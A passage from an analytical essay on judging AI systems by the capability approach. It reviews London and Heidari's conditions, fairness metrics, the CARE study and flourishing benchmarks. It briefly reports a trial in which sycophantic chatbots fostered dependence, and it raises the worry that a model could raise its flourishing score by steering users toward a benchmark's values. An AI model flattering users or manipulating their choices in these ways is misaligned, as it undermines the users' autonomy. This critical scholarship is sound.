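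If Ruth can switch the monitor off, she can still live her old life, so the device is permissible. She might be very glad to have it, but it still doesn't count as advancing her plans, because life with the monitor on has less privacy than her old life at home and less gardening than life at her daughter's. London and Heidari say in their explanation that a new way of pursuing one's plans counts as assistance if nothing else is lost, but the formula itself is stricter and requires the new life to dominate an old one.

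Suppose the monitor also locked the front door at night, reducing her control at home to 4. Condition 1 would still hold because she could move to her daughter's or the care home, and it would fail only if neither would take her. A system could make someone's own home unfit to live in and still meet condition 1, which is why the second condition is needed.

### Five kinds of failure

Condition 2 shows that the permanent monitor wrongs Ruth, but it doesn't identify the kind of wrong. London and Heidari distinguish five kinds by what the other person is trying to achieve and how they go about it.

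| Failure | What the other person does | An example with the monitor |
|---|---|---|
| Unjustified paternalism | Limits someone's options for their own good, without adequate justification | The son installs it because he values her safety above her privacy |
| Coercion | Threatens to make someone's options worse, without any right to | He says he will stop bringing her shopping if she refuses it |
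| Deception | Misrepresents someone's options or what they are worth | He tells her that it detects falls and doesn't mention the video |
| Exploitation | Steers someone's choice for material gain | The supplier gives it away and sells the recordings |
| Domination | Has enough power to get someone to do what they want, whatever that person values | The supplier controls the news she hears through it and uses this to influence her vote |

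London and Heidari treat domination as the general case and the others as forms of it. These forms can overlap, as when the son lies to Ruth for her own good.

London and Heidari illustrate justified paternalism with two friends on a subway platform. One is so absorbed in the conversation that he boards a train going the wrong way, and the other pulls him off. Pulling him off is justified because his friend knows where he wants to go, he is unaware of his mistake, there is no time to tell him, and a tug on the arm is a small burden compared with a wasted journey. Injuring him would be disproportionate. Ruth's son fails this test because he has plenty of time to talk to her. London and Heidari think justified cases are rare, but they accept software that people set up to restrain themselves, such as a program that stops them sending emails when drunk.

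The model handles exploitation least well. Some exploitative offers involve no threats or lies. If the supplier openly offers Ruth the device in exchange for her recordings, she gains an option and can refuse it. London and Heidari argue that unfair treatment of this kind violates the first condition, because Nussbaum's capability for affiliation includes being treated as an equal. But an offer that leaves open every life Ruth could already lead can't empty Q* unless merely receiving it brings all of those lives below the threshold for affiliation. Judging the offer unfair requires a theory of fair exchange, which the two conditions don't contain.

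The conditions can also miss power that nobody has used yet. *Digital Domination* (2025) follows the philosopher Philip Pettit, for whom someone dominates another person if they can interfere in that person's choices at will and with impunity. Suppose the supplier could remove the off switch in any update. Until it did, Ruth would have the same options, so the device would meet both conditions, but on Pettit's view she would already be less free.

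### Where the thresholds would come from

The test uses no weights, but its result still depends on thresholds that people can dispute. If the threshold for control were 7 instead of 5, Ruth's present life at home would be the only one in Q*. The permanent monitor would reduce her control there to 6 and leave Q* empty. It would then violate what London and Heidari, following Nussbaum, regard as a human right.

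London and Heidari don't say how to set θ. *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics* similarly criticizes Nussbaum's threshold as unclear. London and Heidari do say that θ should be the same in every society, whereas Nussbaum lets nations set most of their own thresholds. They allow θ to vary with personal characteristics, so that people with profound disabilities don't have to meet a threshold they can't reach. An evaluator should use this exception sparingly. If someone lowered Ruth's threshold for control because she is frail, even the locked door might look acceptable.

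Basili, Savaglio and Vannucci (2026), in *Sufficientarian Grading Rules and Rankings*, find the literature on what counts as enough "remarkably elusive" about choosing thresholds, and propose putting them to a vote. Under certain assumptions about voters' preferences, they prove that rules such as simple majority with an odd number of voters give nobody a reason to misstate their view. They also let a threshold consist of several alternative minimums. For example, Ruth might have enough with 5 for both health and control, or with 4 for health and 8 for control. This allows a limited trade-off without weights. However, a vote can't guarantee a decent minimum, since a majority of healthy young people might set the minimum for control too low for Ruth.

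### Knowing Q and v

An evaluator would need to know which lives were open to Ruth before the monitor arrived, which are open now, and how she rates them all. As with Joel, watching what she does shows only the life she chose. But it is much easier to show that the monitor fails the second condition than that it passes. One interview may show that Ruth used to have friends round in private and no longer can, and the monitor fails if no other life open to her is as good. To show that it passes, the evaluator would have to account for every one of her best lives.

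Her considered plans are also hard to identify. If she says she wants the monitor gone, her son can answer that this is only a passing preference. London and Heidari warn that other people's estimates of v will often be wrong, so they want to minimize paternalism. *Positive Alignment* (2026) lists as open questions when an AI system may resist a user's stated wishes for the sake of their long-term flourishing and who has the standing to define flourishing.

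Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that London and Heidari's approach needs a deep understanding of what people's options mean and a list of capabilities that is hard to compile. They want an AI system to pursue a measure of human power that needs neither. In their measure, someone who can be sure of attaining any one of k goals has log₂ k units of power. The drawback is that all goals count equally. If Ruth could choose among eight television channels, she would have three units, the same as someone choosing among eight careers.

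### Undecided cases and the warning against automation

Dominance often can't establish that a change is an improvement, as with the switchable monitor. The second condition can prohibit a change because of this same difficulty. If a device permanently raised Ruth's gardening from 4 to 10 and reduced her privacy from 9 to 8, it would fail the second condition, even if she would happily accept the exchange. The best remedy is to let her try the device and return it, because her old life then stays open to her.

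The test also favours the existing arrangement. If the benefits office replaced Design A with Design B, the change would fail the second condition for any of users 1, 2 and 5 whose best lives depended on the support they would lose. Keeping Design A would not fail the test for anyone, because nothing would change, even though user 4 lacks all four capabilities. London and Heidari's principle that everyone is entitled to a non-empty Q* is a reason to help user 4, but they leave open how to rank different people's claims. They suggest judging mass-market products by the common life plans of their users, and warn that such a product may mostly help people who are already privileged.

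London and Heidari offer the model as a shared vocabulary for ethicists and engineers. They do not intend it to be turned into code that checks systems automatically, which they expect would raise serious ethical and technical difficulties.

Their definition of improving real freedom shows why this is good advice, because it has flaws that a person would probably notice but that would make a program return wrong answers. A program that applied the definition literally, comparing capability levels by ordinary dominance, would report that Ruth had gained real freedom even if nothing had changed, because life at her daughter's (8, 6) already dominates life in the care home (8, 5), and both are in Q*. It would also never report a gain for someone whose Q* had been empty, because the definition requires an old life in Q* to improve on. London and Heidari can't have meant this, since they consider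 lifting someone over a threshold the most significant benefit of all. One repair would be to count any change from an empty Q* to a non-empty one as a gain, and otherwise to require a new life that dominates one of the best old ones.

### Parikh's single number

Parikh treats a capability as a function that changes the world from one state to another. People can combine capabilities, for example by walking to a bus stop and then taking a bus to an ice cream shop. A person's score, V, is the value of the best state they can reach. The gain from a new bus line is V with the line minus V without it.

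This gives the size of a gain or loss, which London and Heidari's test can't. If Ruth's gardening and privacy points count equally, her best score is 13 now, 10 with the permanent monitor and 15 with the pendant. But if gardening counts double, home and her daughter's house both score 17 now. The permanent monitor leaves her best score at 17, so Parikh's measure records no loss, even though she would have to move to her daughter's house to keep that score. London and Heidari's second condition would detect this loss. Neither model counts the loss of options that are worse than one the person keeps, though for London and Heidari's model this is true only if the person can still reach the thresholds.

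Parikh pays more attention to how one person's capabilities affect another's. In his example, Sona offers Ravi a car for $600. She paid $500 for it and it is worth $900 to him, so she would gain $100 from the sale and he would gain $300. If Ravi gets a gun and demands the car for nothing, he gains $900 and she loses $500. Parikh points out that the law can make Ravi prefer the sale by punishing the threat enough that it is worth less than $300 to him. London and Heidari would call the threat coercion and condemn it however much Ravi gained.

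The monitor might bring Ruth's son great peace of mind. A planner using Parikh's model could decide that this outweighs a mild loss to Ruth, but under London and Heidari's test, his peace of mind can't make the permanent monitor permissible. The pendant might suit them both, as long as she remembers to wear it.

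## Evaluating AI assistants: scores for the system and outcomes for the user

To apply London and Heidari's conditions to Ruth's monitor, an evaluator has to know what Ruth can do with and without it. Most evaluations of AI systems instead give the system a score, such as the percentage of questions it answers correctly. Such a score is easy to produce and compare, but it is the same for every user, even though users differ in what they can do with the system.

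### Fairness metrics as resource measures

Software that screens job applicants may treat some groups unfairly. Researchers in fair machine learning have proposed many metrics for this problem, such as equal accuracy, which requires the program to be right equally often about each group. Lundgard (2020), in *Measuring Justice in Machine Learning*, argues that such metrics resemble the resource measures Sen criticized in 1979.

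Lundgard divides a metric into a measure, which is what the designers distribute, and a rule for distributing it. In the metric "equal accuracy", the measure is accuracy and the rule is equality. Researchers who don't separate the two can argue about the rule without asking whether accuracy is the right thing to distribute.

Accuracy, like income, is a single number that is easy to compare between people, and it is only a means to something else. An applicant wants a real chance of a job, and equal accuracy may not provide one, just as an equal income didn't make Sen's disabled person as mobile as everyone else.

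Lundgard's main example is job platforms that send timed tests to promising candidates. Suppose a platform makes sure that disabled candidates get a fair number of tests. Some blind candidates use screen readers, which turn the text on a page into speech or braille. If the test doesn't work with screen readers, these candidates get the same test as everyone else but can't complete it. Sending them more tests would improve the platform's fairness metric without helping them.

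The other example is software that suggests the next word as someone types. In 2018, Hashimoto and colleagues treated the accuracy of these suggestions as a resource and applied Rawls's difference principle, which allows inequalities only if they benefit the worst-off. They wanted to improve suggestions for speakers of African-American English, whom such programs usually serve badly. Lundgard points out that some speakers might welcome this, while others might find it insulting for a phone to imitate their dialect. Hashimoto's team tested the program on anonymous online workers who were asked to answer as if they spoke the dialect, so the test couldn't show what actual speakers wanted.

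Accuracy still matters in both examples, since suggestions that are always wrong help nobody. Lundgard also accepts that the 2018 researchers used only one part of Rawls's theory and left out the principles of liberty and opportunity, which take priority over it. The example therefore counts more against their use of Rawls's theory than against the theory itself.

### Sensitivity, publicity and a five-step process

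Lundgard takes two criteria for a measure of justice from the philosophical debate. A measure meets the sensitivity criterion if it accounts for differences between people and their circumstances. It meets the publicity criterion if the public can understand and check it. Accuracy does well on publicity because anyone with the test data can recalculate it, but it does badly on sensitivity. A capability measure is more sensitive, but it needs a lot of information, some of it private, and may not produce a clear ranking.

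Defenders of resource measures say that no measure can meet both criteria. Lundgard describes two replies from capability theorists. One is to accept somewhat less publicity in order to improve what people can do. The other is to let the people affected choose the measure democratically, so that they understand it and have reason to trust it. The second reply works better for the people who took part than for outsiders, who still need some way to check the results.

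Lundgard adapts a five-step process from earlier work by Murphy and Gardoni:

1. Choose the relevant capabilities together with the people the system affects.
2. Choose indicators for each capability, which can be numbers, ratings or written testimony.
3. Convert each indicator to a scale from 0 to 1, unless the group would rather keep some of the evidence in words.
4. Combine the results, for example by averaging them.
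5. Redesign and re-evaluate the system until everyone affected reaches a threshold, then raise the threshold.

The last step protects the people who are worst served, but averaging could undo that protection. Someone who scores 1 on three capabilities and 0 on a fourth averages 0.75, which would pass a threshold of 0.7. A separate threshold for each capability would be safer.

Some of Lundgard's suggested indicators also measure the system instead of the person. For example, the indicator for being able to talk to a human recruiter is whether the platform has customer support, so a platform would pass even if nobody answered its support line. The evaluator should ask candidates, including those who use screen readers, to try to reach a recruiter.

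Lundgard acknowledges that a company with power over the participants could turn the process into "participatory theater". Participants may also conclude, against the company's wishes, that nobody should build the system.

### Auditing the assumptions behind a medical tool

Developers can look for some of these problems before anyone uses their system. In *A Capability Approach to AI Ethics*, Ratti and Graves propose an audit based on two questions: which conversion factors must people have to benefit from the tool, and how did the developers take them into account?

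They illustrate the first question with an American case that Obermeyer and colleagues reported in 2019. A widely used program estimated how ill patients were from how much was spent on their care. The program looked fair as a predictor of spending, but it rated Black patients as healthier than equally sick white patients. Spending is a reasonable sign of illness only among people who can get care, which in the United States depends on insurance, income and where they live. The developers had in effect assumed that everyone had the same conversion factor, access to care.

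For the second question, Ratti and Graves imagine a company that delivers meals to people with diabetes and uses AI to select recipients from their medical records. An unexamined assumption could exclude people at any stage of the work:

| Stage | What the developers might assume | Who could lose out |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | Everyone has a freezer and a microwave | People without secure housing |
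| Collecting data | Records that export cleanly are enough | Patients in underserved areas, whose records may be scans full of errors |
| Handling gaps | Test results are missing at random | Patients who had no transport to the clinic |
| Simplifying the data | Small details are just noise | Patients whose poor access to care shows up only in those details |
| Measuring success | Patients can test their own blood sugar | Patients who know little about managing diabetes |

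The audit has four steps. The developers write a detailed account of how they built the tool. Software then flags the passages that concern conversion factors, using terms an auditor has chosen. Next, ethicists or social scientists at the company compare these passages with research on what patients need. Finally, they hold a workshop with the developers to decide what to change.

Relying on documents is the weak point. If no developer thought about microwaves, the account won't mention them and the software will have nothing to flag. The auditors should therefore start with a list of what patients need and check the account for missing items. Ratti and Graves don't report a completed audit, and even a thorough one would only predict who might fail to benefit, so someone would still have to find out whether the patients could eat the meals.

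### CARE: twelve people and three sources of advice

In *CARE* (Capability Approach for Reproductive Equity), Zhong, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied how people look for information about sexual and reproductive health by observing them using real tools.

Zhong and colleagues follow the chain from resources to well-being backward when designing a tool and forward when evaluating one. A designer starts with the goal of reproductive freedom and names the functionings it involves, such as making an informed choice of contraceptive. The designer then identifies the capabilities behind those functionings and the conversion factors that might get in the way, such as stigma or difficulty understanding medical language. The last step is to decide what the tool should offer, which might be plain answers with sources. An evaluator starts with an existing tool and asks what affects each person's use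 of it, what they can do as a result, what they actually do, and whether their well-being improves.

Zhong and colleagues used the backward reading to set a standard for judging the tools. They took 369 common questions from Bedsider, a birth control website, sorted them into 11 categories and matched each category to some of Nussbaum's capabilities. For example, they matched questions about relationships and communication to affiliation, bodily integrity and emotions. They left out two capabilities, other species and play. Omitting play is odd, because in their own table they interpret it as being able to enjoy intimacy safely.

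They then chose the smallest number of categories that covered the remaining capabilities, which was four, and took one question from each:

- How long does an IUD (a contraceptive device placed in the womb) last?
- Can someone get pregnant during their period?
- Does birth control cause depression?
- What should someone do if their partner can feel the strings of their IUD?

Twelve people took part, three for each question. Each researched their question with Google Search, ChatGPT (GPT-4o mini) and Layla's Got You, a contraception chatbot that matches keywords to fixed answers. They had up to ten minutes with each tool while a researcher watched their screen. They then said what they had learned, assessed the tool for the relevant capabilities and gave an interview.

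The main finding is that the same feature could widen one person's options and narrow another's:

| Feature | Someone it helped | Someone it hindered |
|---|---|---|
| Google's list of separate sources | A woman who felt in control because she could open each link | A woman who found the amount of information too much to understand |
| ChatGPT's confident summaries | A woman who felt surer of her decision | A woman who trusted the answer while knowing she shouldn't |
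| Advice to see a doctor | A woman who trusted the chatbot more because of it | A woman who said it would be useless in the middle of sex |

An average rating for each feature would have hidden these differences. The advice to see a doctor is the clearest case, because both women had researched the same question, about IUD strings. The two women who disagreed about Google had researched different questions, and one may have been easier to look up. With three people per question, the study is too small to show whether they disagreed because of the questions or because of differences between the women themselves.

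Zhong and colleagues sometimes claim more than their evidence supports. They say the same ChatGPT response had opposite effects on two people who asked about depression, one of whom trusted it while the other wanted to check it. But the second person had asked for statistics and received links to studies, so the responses weren't the same. They also report that a man felt distant from the information because he could never use an IUD, and they count this as a constraint on his bodily integrity, even though no tool had taken an option away from him.

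The comparison with existing guidelines for AI design is more persuasive. One of Microsoft's guidelines is to make clear why a system did what it did. An ordinary evaluator would check whether the system shows its sources. Zhong and colleagues would also check whether users can inspect and compare those sources. A list of medical journals might pass the ordinary check without helping most patients.

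The participants were highly educated, and the study was in English and centred on the United States. The researchers coded what people said and matched it to Nussbaum's capabilities, but they didn't score the capabilities numerically, so the results can't show how much anyone gained or lost. Zhong and colleagues say that all three tools would pass ordinary tests of usability and accuracy, but they didn't run any. Layla's repeated answers would probably have shown up in most of those tests.

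Participants could also have felt in control without having control. The study doesn't establish whether they could have acted on what they learned, for example by getting an appointment to have the strings shortened. Newer models have also replaced GPT-4o mini since the study. If an assistant links to its sources by default, people might check them more often, or they might trust the answer because the links are there. An evaluator could repeat the study with a current assistant to find out which.

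### A benchmark that scores the answers

*Measuring AI Alignment with Human Flourishing* (Hilliard, Jagadeesh and colleagues, 2025) introduced the Flourishing AI Benchmark, a fixed set of tests for comparing AI models by scoring how well their answers support a good life. The technology company Gloo directed the work.

Six of its seven dimensions come from the Harvard researcher Tyler VanderWeele. He chose five of these (happiness, health, meaning, character and close relationships) because nearly everyone wants them for their own sake. He added financial stability as a means of sustaining the others. Hilliard and colleagues added faith, citing research by the Barna Group, which studies religion and culture. VanderWeele treats religious community as a path to flourishing rather than a component of it.

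Like the capability approach, this tradition uses several dimensions, but it mostly measures how well people's lives are going rather than what else they could have done.

The original benchmark had 1,229 questions. More than three-quarters had fixed answers, and the mix mainly reflected which tests already existed. The rest asked for advice, and examples on Gloo's *Flourishing AI* (2025) include how to keep up long-distance friendships and what to do about an ethically doubtful task from a boss. Other language models, told to act as experts in each dimension, judged the advice by answering 25 yes-or-no questions, such as whether someone could act on it.

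Each dimension gets three scores: the percentage of factual questions the model answers correctly, the average rating of its advice on that dimension, and the average rating of its other advice that the judge considers relevant to that dimension. Advice about retirement savings that recommends talking to one's family may also count towards relationships, for example. The dimension's score is the geometric mean of the three, and the overall score is the geometric mean of all seven dimensions. Hilliard and colleagues chose the geometric mean to penalise imbalance, as UNDP did for the Human Development Index.

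OpenAI's o3, the best of the 28 models in the first round, shows how this works. Its three scores for faith were 74, 43 and 25, which gives

(74 × 43 × 25)^(1/3) ≈ 43

Its other dimensions scored between 66 and 88, and its overall score, a geometric mean, was 72. An ordinary average would have been about 73, while leaving out faith would have raised the score to 78, so the choice of dimensions mattered much more than the formula. Hilliard and colleagues also set a target of 90 for each dimension, which they call "somewhat arbitrary".

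The choice of judges matters even more. Gloo's *Flourishing AI Initiative* (2025) describes a later version with 807 questions, which Gloo scored twice, first with secular expert judges and then with Christian ones. The leading models scored up to 22 points lower with the Christian judges, who faulted one model's advice on becoming productive again for leaving out confession, vocation and self-sacrificial love. The same judges scored Gloo's own models, which it had trained on a Christian worldview, about 30 points above the leading models. This shows that Gloo can train a model to fit a standard it wrote, but not that the model's users flourish.

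### Why a good answer is not yet a capability

No users take part in the benchmark. Suppose Mara and Joel each ask an assistant how to contest a benefits refusal, and both get the same excellent written answer, with the deadline, the correct form and a sample letter. In Sen's notation, the answer is part of x, the resources a person has. Mara can now contest her refusal, but the answer added nothing if she already knew how. Joel can't read it. The judge scores only the text, so the answer gets the same score in every case.

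A lower-scoring answer might help Joel more. If the assistant read out a free adviser's phone number and little else, he could ring the adviser. But the benchmark gives the minimum score to answers that merely defer to someone else. Its judges also gave 21 out of 100 to a detailed answer about treatments for foot pain, partly because it cited no sources. The CARE interviews suggest that sources matter a lot to some people and overwhelm others, so a fixed penalty for leaving them out can't be right for everyone.

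Scores are still useful for ruling systems out. If an assistant gives the wrong deadline, even people who read well may miss their chance to appeal. A low accuracy score is therefore good evidence that a system will fail its users, while a high one is much weaker evidence that it will help them.

Another problem with a flourishing score is that a model might raise it by steering people towards the benchmark's idea of a good life. *Positive Alignment* distinguishes guidance people have consented to from goals someone else imposes on them. One user may want an assistant that only follows instructions, while another may ask it to hold them to their long-term plans. The second might welcome a reminder to ring their mother, but the first might find it intrusive. A judge can't tell whether the reminder was appropriate without knowing what the user agreed to.

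### Return on Flourishing

Ruan, Teubner and Bremen (2026), in *Optimising for Flourishing*, propose to measure changes in people's lives and compare them with what an AI system costs. They also start from VanderWeele's dimensions, but rearrange them into physical, emotional, financial, relational, spiritual and planetary well-being. Because surveys are slow and expensive, they would add records such as sickness absence. They warn that records can be ambiguous, since more use of mental health services could mean that people's mental health is getting worse or that help has become easier to get.

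The six results go into a weighted sum, F, with weights that add up to 1. If C is the cost of the resources invested, then

Return on Flourishing = (F afterwards − F before) / C

Ruan and colleagues want evaluators to compare the change with what would have happened without the system.

Dividing by cost can favour small projects. Suppose one system costs £1 million and raises F from 60 to 63, while another costs £100,000 and raises it from 60 to 61. The returns are 3 and 10 points per million pounds, so the second system looks better, although people would gain more from the first. An organisation that can choose only one needs to consider the total gain as well as the ratio.

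Because a weighted sum can hide losses, Ruan and colleagues say that an organisation should normally approve a system only if it also meets these conditions:

- No important dimension falls below an agreed threshold.
- No group suffers an unacceptable loss.
- The result holds under other reasonable weights, measures and time periods.
- The system does at least as well as feasible alternatives.

They illustrate the conditions with an imaginary company that introduces AI into about 2,000 jobs over a year, using the departments that adopt it later as a comparison group. Output rises by 15 per cent and errors fall by 12 per cent, but workers lose autonomy, financial security and meaning in their work. This would count as a success in an ordinary business case, but under the proposal the company would have to redesign the system, perhaps by guaranteeing retraining or sharing the financial gains.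 That requirement comes mainly from the conditions, not the ratio. Like London and Heidari's test, the conditions prevent some gains from cancelling out losses, but the people involved still have to decide which losses are unacceptable.

Ruan and colleagues cite Sen, and their definition of flourishing includes the capacity to live a life one has reason to value. Some of their indicators, such as access to health care, come close to measuring capabilities. Many others measure feelings or functionings, such as participation in religious, spiritual or contemplative practices.

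The weights have no empirical basis yet, and nobody has tried the method in the field. Ruan and colleagues say it isn't ready for an AI system to use as a goal to maximize.

### Trials that measure users

Few trials have measured how assistants affect people's lives over time. Ruan and colleagues describe a 2025 trial that randomly assigned people to different ways of using a chatbot, such as text or voice, and measured their loneliness. All the participants used a chatbot, so the trial can't show what would have happened without one.

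In a 2026 trial, Ibrahim and colleagues assigned people to use chatbots that differed in how sycophantic (too ready to agree) they were for three weeks. People with the more sycophantic chatbots became less satisfied with meeting others in person and were more likely to return to the chatbot. These results are better evidence about users than any score for the chatbot's answers, but they don't establish that users lost any options. Users may have had as many friends to see as before but enjoyed seeing them less.

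The number of people someone could call when ill, an indicator Ruan and colleagues suggest, comes closer to measuring options. It may fall even if the person's loneliness score hasn't changed. Most people aren't ill in any given month, so their phone records wouldn't show the loss. An evaluator could give an assistant to a random half of a group for six months, then ask everyone whom they could ring for a lift to hospital tonight.

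The evaluator could also set everyone a practice task, such as contesting a benefits refusal, and let them use whatever help they normally use. The people with the assistant should then try a similar task without it, because the company that runs the assistant could change it or shut it down.
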